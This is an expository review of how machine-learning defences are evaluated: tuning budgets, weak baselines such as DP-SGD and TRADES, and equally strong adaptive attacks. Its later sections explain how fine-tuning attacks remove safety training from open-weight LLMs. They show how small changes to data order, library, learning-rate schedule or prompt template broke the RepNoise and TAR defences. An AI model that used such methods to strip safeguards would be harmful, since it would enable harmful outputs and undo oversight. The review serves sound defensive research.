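Hossain and colleagues tested how much default settings can hide a defence's effectiveness. Their comparison of seven language-model defences had used mostly default settings, and the defences had largely failed. Some were meant for weaker attacks, so the researchers tuned two, Booster and TAR-V (the one-step version of TAR), against a weakened fine-tuning attack. This attack ran for at most 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful, while the full-strength attack could run for up to 1,024 steps on harmful examples.

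They repeated the following procedure for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B:

1. They ran 40 trials of the weakened attack on the undefended model and kept the most damaging configuration.
2. They ran 30 trials of each defence's settings against that configuration and kept the defended model with the lowest StrongREJECT score after the attack.
3. They tuned both the weakened and the full-strength attack again, this time against the defended models.

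The third step matters because a defence can do well against one attack configuration but fail as soon as the attacker changes the learning rate.

Under the weakened attack, they give these scores for three of the six combinations of defence and model:

| Defence and model | Starting StrongREJECT score | Score with tuned defence |
|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
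| TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The wording is unclear about whether the starting scores are for the defence at its default settings or for the undefended model. If they are for the default defence, tuning produced the whole improvement, taking Booster from poor to very good on Qwen3-8B. If they are for the undefended model, the default settings may already have provided some of the protection. Hossain and colleagues state that tuned versions generally did better than the defaults under this attack, so tuning helped in either case, but how much is uncertain.

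The effect on utility is clearer because the tuned and default versions are compared directly. Tuning reduced the loss in MMLU-Pro score in five of the six combinations. For example, the loss shrank from 0.14 to 0.08 with Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 0.13 to 0.07 with TAR-V on Llama-3-8B. This was a side effect, since the sweep selected only for low StrongREJECT scores and set no limit on utility loss. The defaults generally did worse on both safety and utility, which suggests they were a bad fit for these models.

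Tuning did not make either defence effective against the full-strength attack. With both default and tuned settings, every StrongREJECT score was at least 0.82, about as high as undefended models of this size typically scored under malicious attacks. A user worried about a determined attacker would reach the same conclusion from either set of results.

This doesn't prove that no settings could withstand the full-strength attack, because the sweep tested settings against the weakened one. A sweep against the full-strength attack might lead to different settings. The experiment also covered only two of the seven defences. The evidence for the other five still comes from default settings, apart from the repairs to CTRL and SDD.

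### SORA and the fixed-settings policy

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) argues for the third policy. It studies fast adversarial training, which uses a single attack step per batch and so needs less compute than full PGD training. These methods, which include FGSM training, risk a sudden loss of robustness.

SORA tries to prevent this by adjusting the size of the attack step as training proceeds. It keeps a running measure v of how closely the loss follows a straight line in the direction of the attack. The largest step for the next batch is then

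α* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − v) )

or simply α_max if v is 1 or more. When the loss is nearly straight, v is close to 1 and SORA takes large steps. When the loss curves sharply, the steps get smaller. Each value in the image gets a random step size between 0 and α*. The method has three hyperparameters: α_max, α₀ and β, which controls how quickly v changes.

Teymourian and colleagues used the same three values on six datasets and several architectures. They write that they tuned the baselines diligently, but most baselines in the main comparison ran at settings their authors had recommended for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The searches published in the appendix cover five baselines on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images. The robust accuracies in the table below are for a ten-step PGD attack.

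| Baseline | Configurations tried | Robust accuracy at recommended settings | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 5 | 0.78% | 8.65% | 73.26% |
| ZeroGrad | 5 | 5.69% | 16.42% | 88.32% |
| AAER | 10 | 18.84% | 32.58% | 82.26% |
| N-FGSM | 7 | 18.84% | 37.08% | 85.16% |
| ELLE | 6 | 40.52% | 44.21% | 77.70% |

With its fixed settings, SORA averaged 43.56% robust and 84.88% clean accuracy on the same dataset. Its lead over N-FGSM was therefore about 25 points with the recommended settings, but only 6.5 points after seven configurations of N-FGSM were tried. ELLE nearly matched SORA, reaching 43.08% robust and 83.52% clean accuracy with one of its other configurations, but it takes about twice as long to train and uses three times the memory.

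The gap might be larger under stronger attacks. At its recommended settings, N-FGSM's accuracy fell from 18.84% under PGD to 1.90% under AutoAttack, a standard set of more reliable attacks, while SORA's fell from 43.56% to 35.54%. The appendix gives no AutoAttack results for the tuned baselines.

Some of the searches were also narrower than they look. The ten configurations of AAER covered only four values of one setting. A second setting made no difference to the scores where it varied, and a third never changed. N-FGSM did best with the smallest step size tried, and ZeroGrad with the highest threshold, so better values might lie outside the ranges tested. Teymourian and colleagues conclude that no threshold can make ZeroGrad robust on PathMNIST, but its accuracy was still rising at 0.90, the last value they tested.

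They have a good reason for preferring fixed settings. Fast adversarial training exists to save computing time, so a method that needs ten runs to find its settings may end up slower than PGD training. They also point out that tuning for one dataset can hurt accuracy on another. The N-FGSM settings that worked best on PathMNIST lowered the method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. The drop was much smaller for ELLE, where the configuration that scored 43.08% on PathMNIST scored 44.27% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.10% at the recommended setting.

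### Were SORA's settings really untouched?

SORA's fixed settings had been tuned. Teymourian and colleagues calibrated α₀ and β on PathMNIST because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were too easy to show much difference. They published results for 27 configurations on each of the three datasets. On PathMNIST, robust accuracy ranged from 19.90% to 46.85%. The chosen configuration reached 45.56% in this sweep, and raising α₀ from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced that to 19.90%.

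The main comparison on PathMNIST is between SORA, which was calibrated on that dataset, and baselines that mostly used settings from other datasets. SORA also has its largest lead there. On PreActResNet-18, a convolutional network, it beat N-FGSM by 33.6 points under AutoAttack on PathMNIST. The lead was 3.0 points on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, and SORA was 1.1 points behind on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images. SORA had higher clean accuracy on both. Teymourian and colleagues did not tune SORA on either of those two datasets, so they are better tests of its fixed settings.

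In fairness, the chosen configuration was not the most robust in any of the three sweeps, so they didn't just pick the winner for each dataset.

They also write that the search time for "many" baselines was equal to or greater than the time spent on SORA. This isn't enough to judge whether the comparison was fair, because they don't identify the baselines that got less time or list the hours or trials for each method. The published searches on PathMNIST contain 33 configurations for five baselines combined and 27 for SORA alone. These counts don't contradict the statement, since some of SORA's runs may have been part of an ablation study done after its settings were final, and each run of ELLE takes longer. But they show why readers need more than a total, ideally a dated log of every run, including those from SORA's development.

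Teymourian and colleagues also trained small vision transformers, but they had searched for hyperparameters only on two convolutional networks. On PathMNIST, SORA reached 25.74% under AutoAttack, well ahead of the other one-step methods. On CIFAR-10, it scored 21.71%, slightly below plain FGSM training (21.91%) and ELLE (22.05%), and ELLE's clean accuracy was 7.5 points higher. As with the survey of backdoor defences, these results can't show which method would be best on a ViT after tuning.

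### Objections to defaults and to equal budgets

The main problem with default settings is that they favour methods developed close to the target. On PathMNIST, for example, they favour SORA, whose settings came partly from that dataset, over N-FGSM, whose settings came from ordinary photographs.

This bias is smaller when the new models differ about equally from those each method was developed on. Many defences in the survey by Abad and colleagues were developed on similar convolutional networks and datasets, so testing them with default settings gives a rough but useful ranking of how well the released versions work on ViTs. These tests are much less useful for deciding whether any of the defences could work well on ViTs with tuning.

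Equal budgets can favour methods with many settings, because these methods have more ways to improve their scores and to exploit the attack used for tuning. This applies only if the budget is large enough to search those settings. The sweep covered twelve settings for Booster and nine for TAR-V. Counting only the discrete settings, Booster has 5,184 possible combinations and TAR-V has 1,440. The search software used earlier results to choose later trials, which helps, but 30 trials can sample only a small part of either space.

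The choice of settings to tune may have mattered more than the number of settings. Booster's sweep included the weight of its special loss term and the size of its simulated attack step. TAR-V's sweep covered general training choices such as the learning rate, batch size and amount of harmful data, but not the balance between its two losses or the number of simulated attack steps. Both defences got the same number of trials, but only Booster's sweep covered the main parts of its own mechanism. It would be fairer to include each method's own settings in its sweep before adding general ones.

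Setting the tuning budget in hours also favours methods with short trials. For example, a tester could run about twice as many trials of SORA as of ELLE. This advantage seems fair in a field that aims to save computing time.

A more basic objection is that tuning may require information a real defender lacks, such as the attacker's trigger. The developer of an open-weight model can attack it before release, so a developer could run the sweep by Hossain and colleagues. A defender whose data may be poisoned could still plant their own backdoor in a copy of the data and tune against that.

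### Reporting both results

Neither policy can replace the other, so the best solution is to report default and tuned results side by side. If a defence leaves attack success at 51% by default and 8% after tuning, the idea can work on the new family, but users need to run a tuning sweep before installing it. Poor results in both settings are much stronger evidence against the defence than poor default results alone. When the two sets of results rank the methods differently, a paper that calls one method better has to specify whether the user is expected to tune.

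Equal tuning can take a lot of computing time. The successful experiments by Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing time, and the whole study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Tuning 15 defences separately for every combination of the four architectures and three datasets, with 20 trials each, would have required 3,600 extra runs. Repeating the main tests with the tuned settings would have added about 3,000 more, making the study roughly three times as large. Hossain and colleagues needed 300 trials for only two defences and three models before they could start the final attacks.

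Testers can use less compute by tuning only on the target family. In the survey, a sweep on the ViT alone would have needed 900 trials and about 750 repeated tests. That is roughly 1.5 times the compute of the original study, assuming a ViT run uses about as much as the average run.

Teams can reduce the number of tuning trials further by running the defaults first. If an older defence at its default settings already beats the tuned new one, they don't need to tune the older one to show that the new one isn't better. If the new defence is ahead, tuning trials are most informative for the strongest baselines and any that failed surprisingly badly. A team that can't run even those trials can publish the default results alone, as long as it claims only that its defence beats the others as released.

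## How baselines end up too weak

DEEPSEC's version of adversarial training did badly because of mistakes in its code and training, but a baseline can be just as weak when its code is correct. A team proposing a new defence may run an outdated version of the older method, or run it with a setting meant for a goal the other methods don't share. The team may also copy a score from a paper with a different setup, compare against a defence that attackers have already broken, or leave out a simple measure that works nearly as well as the new defence.

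Public leaderboards make it tempting to copy scores. *FastAT Benchmark* points out that the top entries for adversarial robustness use very different networks, and that more and more of them train on hundreds of millions of generated images. A gap between two such scores therefore reflects differences in the networks and training data as well as the defences.

Old scores can also be wrong. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an earlier defence's accuracy under the strongest attack known today. If a paper claimed 99% and a later attack cut this to 80%, new papers should report 80%. Even with a corrected score, a defence may be too weak to be a useful baseline. Sabre's corrected score was 0%, for example, so any defence with a little robustness would beat it.

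### Five privacy defences and a better baseline

The clearest measurements of a weak baseline's effect come from Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They studied defences against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The five defences were heuristic, meaning that they come without a proof of how much they protect:

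- HAMP trains the model to be less confident and randomises the confidence scores it returns.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a fixed level.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns from their predictions, using for each image only the models that did not train on it.
- DFKD trains the final model on synthetic images.
- SSL learns features from unlabelled images and then trains a simple classifier on them. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

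The usual baseline is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each training example's gradient and adds random noise at every step, so that no single example can influence the model much. The noise and the length of training determine ε, which limits how much any membership attack can reveal. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

None of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most evaluations of this kind use the original 2016 algorithm, without newer techniques that raise accuracy at the same ε. They also keep ε at about 8 or below, which requires too much noise for high accuracy on CIFAR-10.

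Aerni and colleagues rewrote all five defences and, where a defence had privacy settings to tune, chose the most protective ones that kept accuracy at or above 88%. They tuned a DP-SGD model by the same rule, using the newer techniques and letting ε grow as large as necessary. They also trained two more DP-SGD models, aiming for about 91% and 92% accuracy.

Aerni and colleagues measured leakage as the share of training images that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of images outside the training data. The standard attack, LiRA, trains many models with and without a given image and checks which group the target model resembles. They first ran it on randomly chosen images, as earlier evaluations had. They then adapted the attack to the defences that needed it and measured leakage only on images designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable ones, such as mislabelled images.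 In a separate experiment with 20,000 undefended models, leakage was 4% across the dataset but 99.9% for the most exposed image.

| Method | Accuracy | Leakage, standard test | Leakage, stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
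| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

The accuracies are from the standard test. In the stronger test they were lower by about half a point at most.

### How much the baseline changed and how much the attack did

The study changed both the baseline and the attack, but the table lets us separate their effects. Under the standard test, the medium DP-SGD model already leaked less than all five defences. It matched HAMP's accuracy with a third of the leakage, and its accuracy was within a point of RelaxLoss and both versions of SSL. For these defences, a better baseline alone would have undermined the claim of a better trade-off.

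It would not have been enough for DFKD, which was more accurate and leaked less than the high-accuracy DP-SGD model under the standard test. The standard test doesn't settle the comparison between SELENA and the DP-SGD models either, because SELENA was more accurate than all of them.

The stronger test alone would have shown that all five defences leak badly. But a reader who knew only DP-SGD models with less than 80% accuracy could still have concluded that any accurate model has to leak that much. Under the stronger test, the high-accuracy DP-SGD model leaked 9.5%, compared with 72.2% for DFKD. The test raised DFKD's leakage about 56-fold, but this DP-SGD model's only about fourfold. HAMP, which leaked the least of the five defences, leaked more than ten times as much as the medium DP-SGD model.

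The new comparison may favour DP-SGD, which got the newest training techniques and a modified network. HAMP and RelaxLoss ran without data augmentation, as in their original papers, and SELENA kept its published settings. Modern training techniques might also help these defences, though they would have to help a great deal to close a tenfold gap. Aerni and colleagues chose the medium DP-SGD model's settings by the calculated ε, so they did not fit the model to the attack used in the test. All their results are for CIFAR-10, and the ranking could differ on other data.

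### Why a baseline without a real guarantee was fairer

The medium DP-SGD model has an ε of about 3,558, and the high-accuracy one has an ε of about 180 million. For an attack that correctly flags a share TPR of the training images and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others, the guarantee is

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance, here 0.00001. At an FPR of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits leakage to about 0.27%. An ε of 8 gives a limit of about 298%, which rules out nothing. So even the DP-SGD baselines that gave up accuracy for an ε of 8 had no useful guarantee on this measure.

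The main argument for dropping DP-SGD's privacy guarantee is that the heuristic defences don't offer one. If DP-SGD has to add enough noise for a proof while its rivals only have to withstand known attacks, it loses accuracy to provide something they don't. Setting the same accuracy target and using the same attacks tests all the methods on the same task. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025), which proposes a heuristic defence, still faults DP-SGD for the accuracy lost to the noise that strict privacy budgets require. That criticism is fair for DP-SGD with a guarantee, but it doesn't apply to a version tuned for accuracy.

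The best argument against using DP-SGD without a meaningful guarantee is that people choose it for its proof. Without that, the evidence for it is that known attacks fail, as with any heuristic. Aerni and colleagues used LiRA against it because they knew of no adaptive attack that does better when the attacker sees only the finished model, but someone may find one. Readers may also wrongly assume that a model labelled "differentially private" has useful protection. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) counts a guarantee as meaningful only when ε is 1 or less.

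These are good reasons to print ε next to the result and to add a second DP-SGD model for users who need a proof. The accurate version still belongs in the comparison when the new defence has no proof either.

Later experiments also suggest that DP-SGD often protects better than its guarantee requires. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) tested three ways of training private models and found that membership attacks did about as well as guessing, even at an ε of 8. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on diffusion models, which generate images, and found that they also fell to near chance at ε values of 1, 4 and 10. DP-SGD is therefore still a serious baseline on a newer model family. But both results are averages over many images, and a few images could still be badly exposed, so *DIME* goes too far in calling DP-SGD a "complete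 defense".

### Early stopping and the return of TRADES

Adversarial training has a longer history of weak baselines. After PGD adversarial training became the standard method, dozens of papers reported improvements over it. TRADES (2019), among the most successful, balances errors on clean images against errors on attacked ones. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10, the share of attacked images it misclassified, was 43.4%.

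Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that much of the apparent progress came from the choice of when to stop training. In PGD adversarial training, robust error fell to 43.2% soon after the first learning-rate drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end. Keeping the earlier checkpoint was enough to match TRADES, whose code already stopped training one epoch after its own learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

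TRADES beats PGD training by 0.8 points when both train to the end, and trails it by 0.2 when both stop early. But early-stopped TRADES beats a fully trained PGD baseline by 8 points, and nearly all of that lead comes from stopping early. The early-stopped scores are somewhat optimistic for both methods because the checkpoints were chosen on the test set. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains from virtually all recent improvements to PGD training.

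This seemed to show that TRADES had no real advantage. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, questioned that conclusion because TRADES also used early stopping. They compared the settings of 21 adversarial training methods and found that even basic settings varied widely. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and weight decay took three different values. TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005.

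That small difference mattered a lot. On one large convolutional network, raising the weight decay of PGD training from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under a PGD attack from 49.45% to 56.60%. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so nobody checking clean accuracy would have noticed a problem. The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the same network, with the other listed settings held constant:

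| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

TRADES is more robust in both columns. But PGD training at 0.0005 is more robust than TRADES at 0.0002, so comparing each method at its usual value ranks them in the wrong order. TRADES also had about two points lower clean accuracy.

On a larger network, the retrained TRADES scored 54.39% on the AutoAttack leaderboard, ranking first among methods that used no extra training data. The runner-up scored 53.74%. This lead is weaker evidence than the table above because Pang and colleagues took the other leaderboard scores from released models, and those methods might also have improved with better settings.

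Comparisons still depend on which PGD baseline is used. *FastAT Benchmark* reports 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for PGD training, and 50.49% with weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average over training. NuAT, one of the fast methods, scored 50.10%, almost six points above PGD training without averaging but slightly below the averaged version. According to the benchmark's description, every method used weight averaging, so the averaged version seems to be the right baseline for NuAT. However, averaging lowered PGD training's clean accuracy by three points, and NuAT took less than half as long to train.

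Teams can avoid some of these problems by also applying to the baselines any improvement that isn't specific to their own method. Teymourian and colleagues say that when an adjustment helped all methods on a dataset, they used it for all of them in the reported results.

### Comparing at equal utility

A defence with a strength setting, such as the amount of noise in DP-SGD, has no single score. Each value of the setting gives a different combination of protection and utility. Tuning two such defences under the same utility limit allows a fair comparison at one level of utility. Repeating this for many limits gives each defence a trade-off curve. In this invented example, the winner depends on the accuracy the user needs:

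| Required accuracy | Leakage of defence A | Leakage of defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2% | 6% |
| 89% | 5% | 8% |
| 92% | 30% | 12% |

Defence A is better at 85% and 89%, and defence B is better at 92%, so a paper that tested only one level could correctly report that either is better. Publishing both full curves shows where they cross and lets users look up the level they need.

This happened with DP-SGD and SELENA. At 91% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked 9.5% in the stronger test, far less than any of the five defences. When Aerni and colleagues pushed it towards 92%, its accuracy rose by less than one point and its leakage rose to 63.2%. SELENA was then more accurate and leaked less, at 52.7%. SELENA is therefore the better choice for a user who insists on 92%, though Aerni and colleagues consider both unsuitable for critical uses. They suggest that such high accuracy may be impossible without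 memorising some unusual training images.

If an existing defence has only one published setting, the tester can tune the other defences to match its utility. Comparing curves also requires equal tuning effort for each defence. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues, 2024) uses curves to compare a privacy defence that adds noise to training and gives less weight to the most exposed images with one that only adds noise. The curve for noise alone varied one setting, while the curve for the combined defence showed the best results from varying three. Some of the distance between the curves could come from the larger search, especially where they are close together.

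### A minimum set of baselines for a new family

A paper that proposes a defence for a new model family, or ports an existing one to it, needs at least four baselines, because each rules out a different explanation for a good result.

| Baseline | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The undefended model, trained well | The attack never worked, or the defence costs too much utility |
| The simplest cheap measure | A small change to ordinary training or use does as well |
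| The strongest earlier method, retuned on the new family | The new method wins only because its rival is out of date or badly set up |
| The proposed method without its new component | The benefit comes from something else in the training recipe |

The undefended model needs the same care as the others. Brännvall and colleagues' undefended model reached only about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.5% for that of Aerni and colleagues. The networks differed, and Brännvall and colleagues trained on half as many images, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a defence that keeps a 70% model at 70% might not preserve the accuracy of a much better one. Brännvall and colleagues also acknowledge that their work lacks a detailed comparison with current DP-SGD baselines.

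The simplest measure depends on the threat. For adversarial training, it is early stopping with a sensible weight decay. For a chat model, it could be a safety instruction in the prompt, which did surprisingly well compared with a more complicated defence on Dream-7B. The measure should fit the same threat model as the defence, so a backdoor defence for people without clean images needs a baseline that also works without them.

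The baseline should be the earlier defence that has best survived later attacks, which may not be the most cited one. It should be trained with current techniques, tuned on the new family, and compared at a utility level close to the new defence's. The best defence on convolutional networks may not be the best on vision transformers, so quickly testing two or three candidates is safer than porting only the previous best. If none of the candidates can run on the new family, the paper can still report that its defence works, but not that it is better than earlier ones.

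Brännvall and colleagues handled the last baseline well. Their undefended model leaked about 18% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Adding noise alone reduced this to about 4%, and weighting the images as well reduced it to about 0.6%. Accuracy stayed close to 70% throughout. Noise therefore explains most of the fall in percentage points, but the new weighting still helped. For a ViT port of Trapping and Removing, the equivalent baseline would keep the extra branch but drop the loss terms that separate it from the main network.

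Carlini and colleagues suggest a related check for defences that include parts not meant to provide security. The tester removes the protective parts and attacks what remains. If the model still looks robust, the remaining parts are probably interfering with the attack, and the full defence's score can't be trusted until the tester fixes the attack.

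## Attacking every ported defence equally hard

A tester can never try every possible attack, so a measured attack success rate is only a minimum. The best attack that the threat model allows might do better:

true attack success = measured attack success + success the test missed

A fair comparison needs attacks that come about equally close to the worst case for every defence, because any difference in how much the test underestimates the best attacks distorts the measured gap. Suppose the test attacks succeed 20% of the time against defence A and 10% against defence B, but the best possible attacks would succeed 25% of the time against A and 60% against B (invented figures). The test would make B look 10 points better than A when it is actually 35 points worse.

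Porting makes it harder to attack every defence equally hard because attacks have hyperparameters, and their defaults usually come from the source setting. If those defaults suit the target family poorly, the attack is weak and the ported defence looks strong. Hossain and colleagues added longer fine-tuning runs to TamperBench's attack searches because some models learn slowly at a given learning rate. They also searched over prompt formats because earlier research had found that the format can change how well an attack works.

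Attacking the undefended target model shows whether the attack works there and how much harm the model can do. After malicious attacks in TamperBench, the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B averaged 0.76 and 0.84 on StrongREJECT. The small model refused almost as rarely (12% versus 10%), but its answers were less specific and less convincing. A tester who ported a defence to the small model and compared it with an undefended 8B model would credit the defence for the small model's lack of ability.

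### Same attack, same budget or same effort

"Equally hard" can mean at least three things. A tester can run one attack with the same settings on every defence. A tester can also tune the attack's settings separately for each defence, using the same search budget each time, say 40 trials. Or a tester can put the same effort into studying each defence and designing an attack against it, which is called an adaptive attack.

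Running one fixed attack on every defence can be unfair. Every attack relies on something, such as useful gradients, and a defence can remove it without making the model any safer. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports the figures below for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They cover TRADES and k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer to make the gradients useless.

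| Attack | TRADES | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| FAB, which follows gradients | 53.45% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack, which searches at random | 59.43% | 20.44% |
| Best of four attacks on each image | 53.08% | 18.50% |

Testing with only FAB would put k-Winners-Take-All 26 points ahead, while testing with only Square Attack would put it 39 points behind. FAB failed on every image that the k-Winners-Take-All model classified correctly, so the 26-point lead reflects a broken attack.

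*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences using only known techniques, and reduced most of them to about the accuracy of a baseline model. For k-Winners-Take-All combined with adversarial training, the original paper had claimed 50.0% robust accuracy. The gradient at any one point described only a tiny region around it, so Tramèr and colleagues averaged over many nearby points, which reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

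A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to fit the new one. People who port a defence can easily repeat this mistake by copying the original paper's attack along with its method.

This kind of mistake can reverse a ranking. One of the thirteen defences, ME-Net, deletes random pixels from an image and reconstructs the rest. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 50% robust accuracy under the attack from its own paper. When Tramèr and colleagues made the attack average over the random deletions, robust accuracy fell to 32%. Adversarial training alone keeps more than 40% on the same type of network, so adding ME-Net made the model less robust.

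Equal human effort is a better goal than an identical attack, but it is hard to measure and has its own biases. A complicated defence takes longer to understand, so equal hours may leave it less thoroughly tested than a simple one. An older baseline may have years of published attacks against it, while a new defence has none. The new defence's inventors know best where it might fail, but they have the least incentive to search for those weaknesses.

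A more useful rule is to keep working on each attack until further effort stops making a difference. For one of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of attack steps and added restarts, and accuracy fell by only one more point. They took this as one sign among several that their attack was close to the worst case. Such a plateau can't prove that no better attack exists, but it is more informative than a record of hours spent.

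### What AutoAttack fixes

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, the suite behind the last row of the table above, because so many papers had tuned their attacks badly. It combines FAB and Square Attack with two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. An image counts as successfully attacked if any of the four attacks works on it. The settings stay the same for every defence, so a team can't weaken the test of its own method by choosing poor settings.

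AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models without random components. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Using a variety of attacks matters a lot. On one model, the first version of PGD left 89.48% robust accuracy and the second left none.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. For defences with random components, they had to average gradients over repeated runs, modify Square Attack and leave out FAB. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs, and it covers only small changes to images. It left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.50% accuracy, far above the 0.16% in the tailored test, though the two teams may have tested slightly different versions. But on ME-Net with adversarial training, AutoAttack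 was more effective than the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues, reducing accuracy to 26.3%.

A more basic problem with any fixed suite is that for every attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. A team that develops its method against AutoAttack therefore needs a different attack for the final test. Tramèr and colleagues also argued in 2020 that no automated tool could test defences comprehensively. Coding agents can now rebuild published attacks, as in *CIPHER*, so adaptive testing probably takes fewer human hours than it did then, although the attack still has to fit the particular defence.

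### Four small changes to the tests of RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a test can easily overrate defences for language models. They used the weights that the inventors of two defences had released.

RepNoise trains a model so that its internal states for harmful requests resemble random noise. The RepNoise paper reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat with this defence still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The version of TAR in this study tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The benchmark uses four-option multiple-choice questions, so a model without the knowledge should score about 25%. The TAR paper claimed that the defence resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

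RepNoise's code had always presented the attacker's training data in the same order, so the attack had no randomness. As their first change, Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, then ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates in the original tests, the most harmful run scored almost the same as the undefended model. They also repeated three attacks from the TAR paper five times each. The paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Each attack's best new run exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The published numbers all fell within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported anything.

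Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used Hugging Face library. The attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise was now as vulnerable as the undefended model. They attribute this to the training code alone in the main text, but list other differences in the appendix. The original attack code trained the model to predict the prompt and the padding (filler that makes texts the same length) as well as the answers, while the new code trained it only on the answers. The new code also generated test answers with some randomness, whereas the original always chose the most likely next token. The experiment therefore shows that the original test was too weak, but not how much of the difference came from the library.

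The third change was to the attack's settings. Some attacks on TAR had failed because the gradients were enormous in the first few steps, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Qi and colleagues changed only the learning rate schedule, so that the early updates were smaller. The attack's results had varied widely, and it had sometimes failed, but it now recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. It took 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number TAR was supposed to withstand. This was a simple adaptive attack, because they first worked out why the defence seemed to hold and then changed the attack to fix that problem.

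Finally, they changed the prompt template without any fine-tuning. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% in the benchmark's plain format. When they put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and read the answers from the full responses, it scored above 45%, which showed that much of the knowledge was still there. TAR's developers independently released a second version after finding biology texts in the data that the model was meant to retain. This version did not have the problem, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. The perplexity of its answers was 16.4, compared with 5.0 for the first version and 3.8 for the undefended model. The other TAR results above are for the second version.

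Most of these changes stayed inside the original threat models:

| Change | Inside the original threat model? |
|---|---|
| Shuffled data | Yes. The attacker chooses the order of the data. |
| Another training library | Yes. Both papers allow fine-tuning, and neither can dictate the software. |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Yes. It is still fine-tuning, with fewer steps than TAR claimed to resist. |
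| Another prompt template | Not a fine-tuning attack. It tests whether TAR had removed the knowledge in the first place. |

In a further experiment, fine-tuning a RepNoise-defended model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful requests. This is a borderline test of the defence, because the threat model allows fine-tuning but RepNoise's stated aim was to withstand *harmful* fine-tuning. The result is still strong evidence against the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information, because harmless examples could hardly have put that information back.

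Qi and colleagues also criticise how the TAR paper summarised its tests. The main table averaged results over 28 attacks, 20 of which fine-tuned the model on the same data set with different settings. The TAR paper reported that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, largely broke the defence, but only two of the 28 attacks used it. If those two raised accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 25% (invented figures), the average would be about 28%. That average would suggest that the defence nearly always works, even though an attacker could largely break it by using LoRA.

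### TamperBench's attack protocol

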